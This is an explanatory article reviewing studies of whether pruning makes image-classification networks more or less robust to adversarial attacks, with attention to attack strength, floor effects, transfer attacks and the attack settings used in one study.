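# Why studies disagree on whether compressed neural networks are less robust

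## Pruning, adversarial attacks and the disagreement between studies

A neural network uses thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it. Pruning removes some of these weights so that the network is smaller and needs less computation, which helps it run on a phone or in a car. Engineers check that the pruned network still names objects correctly, but this doesn't show whether it is still as hard to fool. An attacker can often make a network give a wrong answer by changing an image so slightly that no human viewer would notice. Since about 2018, researchers have studied whether pruning makes networks more or less vulnerable to such changes, with some studies finding more and others less.

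### How pruning works

Pruning usually has three steps. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, trained a network, removed every weight with an absolute value below a threshold, and then retrained the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones. With retraining, accuracy held until about a tenth of the connections were left, compared with about a third without it. Researchers often repeat the last two steps several times, removing a few more weights each round.

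*What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 81 papers, and nearly all the methods in them derive from this recipe. The methods differ in how they score the weights, how fast they remove them and how they retrain. Most continue training from the surviving weights, which is called fine-tuning. Some first rewind the surviving weights to their values from earlier in training.

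Pruning methods also differ in what they remove. Unstructured pruning sets small individual weights to zero wherever they occur. Each layer keeps its original dimensions, and Cheng, Zhang and Shi (2023), in *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning*, point out that such a network runs faster only with special software or hardware. Structured pruning removes whole units. In an image network, these are typically filters, small blocks of weights that slide across the image and each produce a map of where some pattern occurs. Li, Kadav and Durdanovic (2016), in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, removed filters together with their maps, which leaves a smaller ordinary network without scattered zeros. This cut the computation of VGG-16, a standard image network, by up to 34%.

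Two numbers describe how much a method has removed, and papers switch between them. Sparsity is the share of parameters removed. Compression rate is the original parameter count divided by the count that remains. If the rate is $r$, the sparsity is

$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{r}.$$

Han and colleagues cut AlexNet, an early image network, from 61 million parameters to 6.7 million. That is a compression rate of about 9 (61 / 6.7) and a sparsity of 89%, since 11% of the parameters remain. At high sparsity, a small difference in percentage can mean a large difference in size. A network at 95% sparsity has half as many weights as one at 90%, and its compression rate is 20 instead of 10. Blalock and colleagues found that many authors use "compression ratio" to mean sparsity, and that "percent pruned" means the share removed in some papers and the share kept in others.

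### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a network misclassifies it. Formally, take an image $x$ that the network classifies correctly as $y$. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that $x + \delta$ is still a valid image, the network no longer answers $y$, and the size of $\delta$ stays within a limit $\epsilon$. That limit is the perturbation budget. It means nothing until one says how to measure size, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three measures in common use:

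- $L_0$ counts the pixels that change at all.
- $L_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. Under this measure the attacker may alter every pixel, so long as none of them moves by more than $\epsilon$.

The choice of measure affects which changes to an image count as large. In a 28 by 28 grayscale image with brightness between 0 and 1, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an $L_0$ size of 784, an $L_2$ size of 2.8 and an $L_\infty$ size of 0.1. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives a size of 1 on all three measures. The single-pixel change is therefore larger under $L_\infty$ but much smaller under $L_0$ and $L_2$. Most work on pruning uses $L_\infty$, and the usual budgets are 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes).

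The simplest way to find an adversarial example is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. The method keeps only the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel by the whole budget in one step. Goodfellow and colleagues explained that this crude step works because small changes to many pixels add up. If a unit has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing each input by $\epsilon$, with the sign matched to its weight, shifts the unit's output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with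 the number of pixels even though $\epsilon$ stays tiny. With a budget of 0.25, the method fooled one MNIST network on 89.4% of images.

A single step can miss, because the gradient describes the loss only close to the starting point. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh each time. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the update is

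$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ pulls any pixel that has strayed beyond the budget back to its edge. The search usually starts from a random point inside the budget.

Attacks differ in strength even when the network and the perturbation budget are the same. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that got 87.3% of unaltered test images right. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. An attack may fail because its search was poor, so accuracy under any attack is only an upper limit on the network's robustness. For example, existing attacks succeeded only 0.5% of the time against a defense called defensive distillation, but Carlini and Wagner's new attacks succeeded every time.

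PGD can also fail. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some failures to the fixed step size and others to the usual loss function. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different losses, an attack that looks for the smallest change that works, and an attack that searches at random without gradients. None of them needs tuning, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 79.67% under the PGD version with the usual loss and 40.22% under the full set.

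AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 published networks, and the drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defenses, and it has since become the usual reference. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to score more than 120 defended networks, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

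The main defense is adversarial training, in which the network is trained on attacked images with their correct labels, either instead of clean images or alongside them. Mądry and colleagues formulated it as a min-max problem, in which the attacker changes the images to maximize the loss and training adjusts the weights to minimize it.

Corruption robustness is a network's accuracy on images degraded by noise, blur, bad weather or file compression, with no attacker involved. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The test measures average performance on the same corruptions for every network, whereas an adversarial attack searches for the worst case for a particular network.

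### Four ways to report the result

Suppose a test set has $N$ images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, the network's answer to an image is $f(x_i)$, and $x_i'$ is the attacked version of that image. Studies of pruning report one or more of these quantities:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of } i \text{ with } f(x_i) = y_i}{N}$$

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of } i \text{ with } f(x_i') = y_i}{N}$$

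$$\text{robustness gap} = \text{clean accuracy} - \text{robust accuracy}$$

$$\text{robustness ratio} = \frac{\text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

By convention, an image that the network misclassifies without any attack counts as a failure in both clean and robust accuracy. Under 20-step PGD, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8%, which gives a gap of 41.5 points and a ratio of 0.52. Robust accuracy, the gap and the ratio are hard to interpret unless the attack and its budget are also reported. Some theoretical work, including *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025), defines the gap in terms of loss instead of accuracy, so the "robustness gap" reported in two papers may not be the same quantity.

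### What the studies disagree about

Pruning could plausibly make a network either less or more robust. Mądry and colleagues found that resisting strong attacks takes a larger network than classifying clean images does. When they trained their smallest networks against PGD, the networks failed to learn and gave the same answer for every image. This suggests that pruning should reduce robustness. But a network with fewer weights has less capacity to fit accidental features of its training data, and some researchers have argued that this should make it more robust.

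Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023) reviewed the existing experiments in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*. They found two studies reporting that pruning by itself harms robustness and two reporting that it helps, and they judged that the two favorable studies presented considerably more evidence. They also noted that both favorable studies retrained their networks after pruning and that neither reported results for PGD.

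Pavlitska and colleagues took the first point as confirmation that leaving out retraining weakens robustness. That may be right, but the four studies are not enough to show it. The favorable papers all used retraining and none used PGD, so it is unclear whether retraining made the networks more robust or weaker attacks only made them look more robust. The studies also used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing what to prune.

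Their other main conclusion was that the effect of pruning depends on whether a study compares networks of equal or different capacity, which here means roughly the number of parameters. A network that keeps a tenth of its weights can be compared with its dense parent, which is ten times larger, or with a small dense network that has the same number of parameters. Two of the studies in the review, both of which used adversarial training, found pruned networks much more robust than compact networks of similar size. But small dense networks are easy to beat if they do as badly under adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues found. The same pruned network could be more robust than the small network and less robust than its parent, so one author could accurately write that pruning helps and another that it hurts.

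Pavlitska and colleagues found one fairly consistent pattern across the studies. Pruning can preserve or even improve robustness up to some level of compression, beyond which robustness falls before clean accuracy does. This pattern is not enough to determine where that level lies or how much of the early improvement comes from pruning.

The disagreement has continued since. In 2025, Barsbey and colleagues called the earlier research "equivocal". *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proved that, for networks that learn to control simulated robots, pruning can only improve certified robustness, which is a mathematical guarantee rather than a score under attack. In its experiments, robustness for one of the robots rose at first, then fell sharply once pruning went past 50%.

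In August 2026, Dangarikar and Merkel still described the findings as "contradictory" in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*. They suggested that the answer depends on what a study prunes, when, by what criterion, and whether it uses adversarial training. In their own experiment, pruning had almost no effect. A small adversarially trained MNIST network scored 91.2% under PGD before pruning, 92.3% at 60% sparsity and 89.6% at 80%, and repeated runs differed by about one point. But MNIST is a weak basis for a general claim. Blalock and colleagues warn that its images are so simple that results may not carry over.

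### Confounds

Suppose a garage removes the back seats from one of two identical cars and also gives that car new tires. If it then stops in a shorter distance than the other car, the test cannot separate the effect of removing the seats from the effect of the tires. The tires are a confound. A confound is a difference between the things compared, other than the change under study, that could explain the result. Putting new tires on both cars, or on neither, would remove it.

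Comparisons of pruned networks have the same weakness, because the pruning procedure changes more than the number of weights. Han and colleagues trained AlexNet for 75 hours and then retrained the pruned version for another 173, so the pruned network received more than three times as much training as the original. This hardly matters for their purpose, which was to save memory and energy. But if someone found the pruned network more robust, it would be hard to tell whether the pruning or the extra training was responsible.

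Comparisons of pruning methods can mislead when the methods start from different networks. Blalock and colleagues trained two copies of one image network at different learning rates (sizes of training step) and pruned both with the same two methods. The worse method could appear better if each method started from a different copy, even when results were reported as the change in accuracy instead of accuracy itself. Poor training settings add to the problem. *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023) reports that several pruning papers used such settings, and that a larger learning rate during fine-tuning is enough to improve the results.

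Those two papers deal with accuracy on clean images. Studies of robustness add an attacker and new measures, and five confounds recur in them. The first is attack strength, since a pruned network that withstands FGSM may collapse under PGD or AutoAttack. The second is the structure of pruning, since two networks at 90% sparsity can be very different if one has lost scattered weights and the other whole filters. The third is the baseline, which may be the pruned network's dense parent, a dense network of the same size, or something else. The fourth is retraining, which gives the pruned network extra training that the baseline may never have had, sometimes on different data. The fifth is the measure reported. Robust accuracy, the gap and the ratio are different quantities, so the choice to report only one of them determines which question a study answers.

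## Ordinarily trained networks under weak and strong attacks

The simplest way to test how pruning affects robustness is to leave out adversarial training. Researchers train a network on clean images, prune it, retrain it on clean images, and attack both the original and the pruned network. Three studies did this between 2018 and 2021. One found that moderate pruning improves robustness, another found that heavy pruning reduces it, and the most recent found small gains for most networks and a loss for one. The studies differ in how much they pruned and how strong their attacks were.

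### Opposite results in 2018

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, pruned two small MNIST networks and two larger CIFAR-10 networks, removing the smallest weights in rounds and retraining after every round. They measured robust accuracy under two attacks with an $L_\infty$ budget, FGSM and a randomized FGSM that takes a small random step before the gradient step. They also used DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which search for the smallest $L_2$ change that fools the network, and measured the average size of that change. Both measures rose with sparsity up to a threshold and then fell, sometimes while clean accuracy was still intact.

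They also downloaded two very sparse MNIST networks and compared them with their dense parents. One, with 98.2% of its weights removed, was more robust than its parent under FGSM (38.2% accuracy against 26.6%) but less robust under DeepFool, which needed a smaller change to fool it (1.11 against 1.39). The other, with 99.1% removed, was less robust than its parent under both attacks.

Guo and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect a benefit. Suppose a network gives each class $k$ a score $g_k(x)$ and answers with the highest-scoring class, $\hat{y}$. Close to $x$, a change $\delta$ cannot alter the answer as long as

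$$\|\delta\|_p \le \min_{k \ne \hat{y}} \frac{g_{\hat{y}}(x) - g_k(x)}{L_k},$$

where $L_k$ is the fastest rate at which the lead over class $k$ can change near $x$. They proved that an upper bound on the average value of $L_k$ falls as the network loses more weights, and a smaller $L_k$ means a larger safe distance. But the proof deletes weights at random and leaves the others as they were. Real pruning deletes the smallest weights, which contribute least to $L_k$, and retraining can then enlarge the survivors. Deleting weights may also shrink the lead in the numerator, which the theorem doesn't cover.

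Wang, Ding and colleagues (2018) reached the opposite conclusion in a short workshop paper, *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks*. They trained a three-layer MNIST network, pruned it in one step, and fine-tuned it for as long as they had first trained it. Clean accuracy stayed at 99.0% after they removed 98% of the weights, but accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.1 fell from 70.3% to 47.1%. Removing whole filters instead, which cut 75% of the parameters, lowered it to 52.8%. A larger network on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. At the smallest FGSM budget, its accuracy fell from 66.1% to 54.9% after they removed 94% of the weights, and to 49.9% after they removed filters containing 60% of the parameters.

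A NeurIPS (2018) reviewer of Guo and colleagues' paper objected that workshop papers from the same year had reached the opposite conclusion and that Guo and colleagues had not explained why. The results probably differ partly because the groups pruned by different amounts. On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, the unpruned networks start close together, at 70.3% for Wang and colleagues and 73.9% for the convolutional network of Guo and colleagues. But Wang and colleagues chose the smallest network that kept its clean accuracy, and Guo and colleagues found that robustness may already have fallen by that point. The amount of pruning explains the filter results less well, because Guo and colleagues removed only individual weights.

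### Small gains under a single-step attack

Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, made the broadest case that pruning improves robustness. They removed filters, layers or both from image networks, fine-tuned the pruned networks on clean images, and attacked them with FGSM at 8/255. They also tested the networks on blurred and otherwise degraded images, and on images with a black square over the center. On CIFAR-10 they used ResNet56 and MobileNetV2, which have shortcut connections that skip over layers, and VGG16, which has none, so removing its layers is difficult. The table gives the change from the unpruned network in percentage points.

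| Network | Removed | Accuracy under FGSM | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56 | filters | +3.68 | +0.60 |
| ResNet56 | layers | +3.20 | +0.84 |
| ResNet56 | both | +0.36 | −0.60 |
| MobileNetV2 | filters | +0.64 | +0.37 |
| MobileNetV2 | layers | +1.44 | +0.15 |
| MobileNetV2 | both | +1.05 | +0.17 |
| VGG16 | filters | −2.21 | +0.89 |

The largest FGSM gain, 4.29 points, came from ResNet56 with a different rule for choosing filters. Four other rules gave gains of 3.00 to 3.75 points. Jordao and Pedrini suggested that deeper networks gain more because they have more surplus capacity, but three networks are too few to establish that. The gains are also small in absolute terms. ResNet56 classified 21.60% of attacked images correctly before pruning and 25.28% after. The pruning was mild, removing only 10% of this network's filters. The tables report no spread across training runs,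 so it is hard to tell whether a one-point gain is more than random variation.

Jordao and Pedrini fine-tuned the pruned CIFAR-10 networks for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). They don't report giving the unpruned network the same extra training, so the gain could come partly from unequal training time.

Another of their experiments should help to settle this. They took the pruned ResNet56 architecture, gave it random weights and trained it from scratch. The idea comes from *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2018), which defines two versions. In Scratch-E, the small network trains for the same number of epochs as the large one. In Scratch-B, it trains with the same computation budget, which allows more epochs because each one takes less computation. *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* also reads "E" as epochs and "B" as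 budget. But Jordao and Pedrini's text defines Scratch-B as the same number of epochs and Scratch-E as double that number, so the labels look swapped.

Under FGSM, the network in the paper's Scratch-E row gained 1.64 points over the unpruned network, the one in its Scratch-B row gained 3.64, and the fine-tuned one gained 3.68. If the rows follow the definitions in the paper's text, a pruned architecture trained exactly as long as its parent gained 3.64 points, and extra training explains almost none of the benefit. If they follow Liu and colleagues' definitions, equal training gained only 1.64 points, and doubling the training more than doubled the gain. Nothing else in the paper shows which definitions apply. There is some gain with equal training in either case, but its size is uncertain by a factor of about two.

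The same numbers weaken Jordao and Pedrini's conclusion that fine-tuning beats training from scratch. Fine-tuning leads the better scratch run by 1.28 points averaged over all three kinds of attack, but by only 0.04 points under FGSM. Most of the lead comes from the black-square images.

They also removed single filters without any retraining, which rules out training time as an explanation. For 8% of the filters, removal raised accuracy under FGSM without lowering clean accuracy. When they allowed clean accuracy to drop by up to one point, the figure was 80%. These percentages count any gain, however small, so they don't show how much removing a filter improves robustness, but FGSM accuracy does seem easy to raise.

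### Why one step can fail where many succeed

FGSM uses its whole perturbation budget in a single step. If the loss curves along the way, that step can overshoot the images that would have fooled the network.

For example, suppose an attacker can change a single number by at most 1 in either direction. Let the network's lead for the correct answer be

$$m(\delta) = 1 - 5\delta + 5\delta^2,$$

so that the network is wrong wherever $m$ is negative. At $\delta = 0$ the lead shrinks as $\delta$ increases, so FGSM moves all the way to $\delta = 1$. The lead there is 1 again, and the network answers correctly. An attack that moves 0.1 at a time gets to $\delta = 0.3$ on its third step, where the lead is −0.05 and the network is wrong. FGSM would count this image as robust even though a smaller change fools the network.

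Pruning and retraining may change how sharply the loss curves. If they make it curve more, FGSM's single step will fail more often, and the pruned network will look more robust than it is. The 21.60% and 25.28% that Jordao and Pedrini report are therefore upper limits, and the true values could be in either order. The same problem applies to the $L_\infty$ results of Guo and colleagues, but it does not affect their $L_2$ results in the same way, because DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack take many steps.

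*Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, August 2026) attacked a dense ResNet-50, trained without adversarial training, at 8/255. Its accuracy was 65.1% under FGSM and 5.7% under PGD with ten steps. FGSM overstated the network's robustness by 59 points, so a gain of three or four points measured with it could easily be spurious.

### When both networks score zero

Switching to PGD doesn't solve the problem by itself. Wang and colleagues ran PGD with 40 steps and a budget of 0.3 on their MNIST networks. The unpruned network got 0.3% of the images right and both pruned networks got 0.0%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.5% and 0.0%. Wang and colleagues concluded correctly that none of the networks could withstand the attack, but accuracies this close to zero don't show which network is more robust.

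This is a floor effect. An attack budget that reduces both networks to zero accuracy hides any difference in their robustness. *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues, 2024) shows the same effect. A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and then pruned by filters scored 0.00% at 8/255, both before and after fine-tuning on clean images. This budget, the standard one for CIFAR-10, is too large to show differences between networks like this.

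The difference reappears at smaller budgets. Sazdar and colleagues compared their dense network with an 80% sparse version at five budgets, on images from PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The table gives accuracy in percent on image styles used in training.

| Budget | FGSM, dense | FGSM, sparse | PGD, dense | PGD, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 96.0 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 96.2 |
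| 0.5/255 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 81.0 | 91.4 |
| 1/255 | 87.0 | 92.5 | 65.0 | 85.0 |
| 2/255 | 80.5 | 88.4 | 35.5 | 69.3 |
| 4/255 | 72.5 | 81.6 | 15.7 | 40.7 |
| 8/255 | 65.1 | 71.5 | 5.7 | 12.4 |

Under PGD, the sparse network leads by almost 34 points at 2/255 and by about 7 at 8/255. On an image style not seen in training, the lead at 8/255 disappears (4.1% for the sparse network and 4.4% for the dense one). On a second dataset, of everyday objects, the lead is 15 points at 2/255 and less than 2 at 8/255. A study could therefore find that pruning makes a large difference or very little, depending on whether it tested only at 2/255 or only at 8/255.

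Sazdar and colleagues provide the strongest evidence here that pruning can make an ordinarily trained network more robust. The usual objection about retraining doesn't apply, because they froze the parent's weights and learned only which ones to delete. But they used only five to ten PGD steps and no gradient-free attack, so they may have missed adversarial examples that a stronger attack would find. Their method is also unusual in that it tends to keep weights that different image styles push in the same direction during training. Ordinary pruning by weight size, at the same sparsity and without retraining, cut clean accuracy on unseen styles from 84% to 47%. The result may therefore depend on which weights they removed. By contrast, Barsbey and colleagues found that networks whose weights are concentrated in a few neurons were easier to attack.

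Thorsteinsson and colleagues also report one result clearly above zero. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, their two dense networks scored 0.15% and 0.02% at 8/255. After they removed 80% of the parameters and fine-tuned on clean images, the same architectures scored 5.69% and 6.95%. However, they used only the two gradient-based PGD attacks from AutoAttack. Their adversarially trained dense networks also scored below 0.4% on this dataset, which suggests a problem with the training. These results are therefore weak evidence that pruning improves robustness.

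Measuring distance instead of accuracy also avoids the floor, and Guo and colleagues did this with DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The average change needed to fool a network doesn't drop to zero because of a large attack budget, so their $L_2$ results are better evidence for moderate pruning than their FGSM results. An attack that searches poorly can still overestimate the distance, and they noticed that some DeepFool attacks failed on their ResNets.

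### Attacks transferred from the dense parent

Adversarial images made to fool one network often fool others too, so researchers can test a pruned network in two ways. In a direct attack, they compute the images from the pruned network's own weights. In a transferred attack, they compute them from another network, usually the dense parent, and feed them to the pruned one.

Jordao and Pedrini ran FGSM both ways on ResNet56. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

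| Images made on | Tested on unpruned | Tested on pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned ResNet56 | 21.60 | 32.73 |
| Pruned ResNet56 | 33.91 | 25.28 |

They took the 32.73% as further evidence that pruning defends against attacks. It is 11 points above the unpruned network's accuracy under direct attack, three times the 3.68-point gain they found when they attacked each network directly. But transfer in the other direction was even less effective, with the unpruned network classifying 33.91% of the images made on the pruned network correctly. By the same reasoning, *not* pruning would be a defense. The transferred attacks measure how much the two networks differ, since an attack is less effective on a network other than the one it was made for. MobileNetV2 shows the same pattern. Its two versions scored 24.21% and 24.84% under direct attack, while under transferred attacks the pruned network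 scored 27.17% and the unpruned one 28.29%.

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023) tested pruned networks only with transferred attacks. They removed up to half the filters from four image networks, made every attack image on the dense parent, and gave the same images to the parent and its pruned copies. They concluded that pruning leaves robustness about the same, but the copies had an advantage because they faced a transferred attack while the parent faced a direct one. The results also show the floor effect. Under PGD, a dense ResNet50 scored 7.8% on CIFAR-10 and its pruned copies scored between 7.1% and 8.3%, all below the 10% that random guessing would give.

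An attack's name doesn't guarantee its strength either. In the same study, the Carlini-Wagner attack left the dense ResNet50 with 68.3% accuracy. Carlini and Wagner's own version broke even a defended network, so the accuracy probably stayed this high because of the default settings of the software toolbox Vora and colleagues used.

Transferred attacks matter in practice because the dense version of a network is often public, while the pruned version inside a particular phone or camera may not be, so an attacker may have only the dense one. Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2018) studied transfer between compressed and uncompressed networks as a question of its own in *To Compress or Not to Compress*. Vora and colleagues found that PGD images from the parent fooled the pruned copies about as often as they fooled the parent, so an attacker with only the public version would not be at much of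 a disadvantage. This result doesn't show how the copies would do against an attacker who had their weights.

### Controlling for attack strength

Researchers comparing an ordinarily trained network with its pruned version should attack each one directly and at several budgets. At least one budget has to leave the unpruned network with middling accuracy, since a difference in either direction can only show up there. In the PACS experiment, 1/255 and 2/255 would be suitable. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used a similar range of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

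The attack also has to be strong enough at each of these budgets. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats the advice of a 2019 checklist to adapt the attack to the network, use several kinds of attack, and check that each one has converged. A simple convergence check for PGD is to double the number of steps and see whether accuracy falls further. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost 4.2 points of accuracy when PGD went from 7 steps to 20, which is more than the gain that Jordao and Pedrini found for ResNet56 under direct attack. An attack without gradients, such as the random search in AutoAttack, still works when pruning has only made the gradients less useful. Researchers who also test transferred attacks should report them separately, and in both directions.

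## Filters or single weights: one experiment with nine pruning methods

The studies compared so far differ in how much of the network was pruned, what was removed and how the networks were attacked, so it is hard to tell why their results disagree. Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021) varied most of these factors in one study, *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*. They trained every network on clean images only and attacked each pruned network directly.

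Merkle and colleagues used a five-layer network for MNIST, a network similar to VGG11 and an 8-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, and ResNet18 for Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. Their nine pruning methods combine three kinds of unit with three ways of choosing which units to remove. The units are single weights, whole filters, and kernels, which are the slices of a filter that each process one input feature map. The methods remove the units with the smallest weights in each layer, the units with the smallest weights in the whole network, or units picked at random. Random removal served as a sanity check, since a rule for choosing units should do better than chance.

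Merkle and colleagues trained each network until it stopped improving, removed half of the remaining weights, retrained it, and repeated this up to a compression rate of 64, which leaves about 1.6% of the weights. This gives seven rates, counting the unpruned network as rate 1. They then ran one attack for each norm, with four budgets per attack: PGD for $L_\infty$, the Carlini-Wagner attack for $L_2$, and the Brendel-Bethge attack for $L_0$, which starts from an image of a different class and moves along the border between right and wrong answers toward the original image. They count 3,048 results, though the factors they list multiply to 3,024.

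### Budgets set on the unpruned network

Merkle and colleagues chose the budgets separately for each network and attack. They intended the weakest budget to lower the unpruned network's accuracy only slightly and the strongest to fool it on more than half of the images. This guards against the floor effect.

For ResNet18, the strongest budgets follow the rule, leaving the unpruned network with 34.77% accuracy under $L_\infty$, 27.66% under $L_0$ and 21.64% under $L_2$. The weakest budgets lower accuracy more than the rule allows. Clean accuracy is 85.57%, but accuracy is only 74.61% under the weakest $L_\infty$ budget, 0.125/255, and 61.88% under the weakest $L_2$ budget. This does little harm to the comparison, since every budget still leaves the unpruned network in a range where a difference could show. Heavily pruned networks can still fall to about chance for ten classes, as at rate 16,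 where accuracy under the strongest $L_2$ budget is 9.22%.

### One network, three answers

The table gives ResNet18's accuracy in percent after Merkle and colleagues removed the smallest single weights across the whole network.

| Attack and budget | Rate 1 | Rate 2 | Rate 4 | Rate 8 | Rate 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.57 | 86.21 | 86.58 | 86.82 | 86.01 |
| $L_\infty$, 0.125/255 | 74.61 | 75.00 | 75.23 | 74.61 | 72.19 |
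| $L_\infty$, 1/255 | 34.77 | 37.73 | 34.69 | 25.78 | 15.78 |
| $L_0$, 20 | 68.05 | 70.62 | 69.30 | 66.56 | 62.11 |
| $L_0$, 70 | 47.66 | 48.44 | 46.17 | 38.67 | 25.08 |
| $L_2$, 10 | 61.88 | 60.94 | 62.42 | 61.33 | 51.48 |
| $L_2$, 25 | 21.64 | 24.30 | 18.75 | 14.69 | 9.22 |

Clean accuracy hardly moves from left to right. Robust accuracy at 1/255 rises by 2.96 points at rate 2, returns to its starting level at rate 4, and has fallen by more than half at rate 16. (The paper prints the first gain as 2.50 points, and two of its other printed margins don't match the accuracies beside them either, so the differences given here come from the accuracies.)

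A researcher who stopped at rate 2 could therefore report that pruning helps, while one who went straight to rate 16 could report that it does serious harm. The result also depends on the budget, since at rate 8 the network loses nothing at 0.125/255 but 9 points at 1/255. The 2018 disagreement between Guo and colleagues and Wang and colleagues fits this pattern.

Under $L_\infty$ and $L_0$, moderate pruning left robustness roughly stable and heavy pruning reduced it, and this pattern changed little with the pruning method. Under $L_2$, however, filter pruning seemed to help. Merkle and colleagues found that some form of it made the network more robust than the unpruned one even at high compression rates. Removing the smallest filters worked best for moderate pruning, and removing random filters worked best for heavy pruning. They advised a defender who expects $L_2$ attacks with a budget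 of up to 15 to prune filters by size.

This result looks odd because it would be surprising if pruned networks were harder to fool than the unpruned network when they were so much less accurate on clean images. At rate 16, the ResNet18 that had lost its smallest filters across the whole network classified only 66.62% of clean images correctly, and the one that had lost random filters classified 80.35%. At rate 64, the figures were 37.92% and 61.51%.

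### Could the attack settings explain the $L_2$ result?

The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a change $\delta$ that makes

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + \delta)$$

as small as possible. Here $f$ measures how far the network still is from a wrong answer, and the constant $c$ sets how much that counts against the size of the change. If $c$ is too large, the attack reaches a wrong answer by making a bigger change than it needs. The network then looks more robust than it is, because an attack that overshoots the budget counts as a failure.

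Merkle and colleagues ran the attack with the software library Foolbox, using a step size of 1 and a starting constant of 100. Foolbox's defaults are 0.01 and 0.001, so their values were 100 times and 100,000 times larger. The search adjusts the constant, but it had only nine rounds. If it halves the constant after each round, the ninth round still uses about 0.39, hundreds of times the default starting value.

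They report that these settings gave the best results, but they list one setting for all networks and don't say which network they tuned it on. A fixed setting can suit one network and not another, even when the two are equally easy to fool, because $f$ depends on the size of the network's class scores. If pruning and retraining double the scores, the same $c$ has twice the effect.

The attack's strength does vary between networks when the settings stay the same. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared over 100 attack implementations by how close each came to the smallest successful changes that any of them found. An attack that always matched the best would score 100%. Foolbox's Carlini-Wagner attack with nearly default settings scored 95.8% on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, and 94.4%, 77.0%, 67.3% and 58.3% on four defended networks. Those networks differ from each other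 more than a pruned network differs from its parent, so the variation among Merkle and colleagues' networks may be smaller. The 95.8% score also shows that the default settings can work well on an ordinarily trained network.

The ResNet18 results allow a more direct check. An attack image that PGD makes with a budget of 1/255 changes no value by more than 1/255. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for this kind of network, has 150,528 values, so the $L_2$ size of the whole change is at most

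$$\frac{\sqrt{150{,}528}}{255} \approx 1.52.$$

Every such image therefore fits easily inside the smallest $L_2$ budget, which is 10. PGD reduced the unpruned network's accuracy to 34.77%, so the network's true accuracy at that budget can't be higher. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, its measured accuracy was 61.88%. The attack missed adversarial examples for at least 27% of the images, although it could make changes more than six times larger than PGD's.

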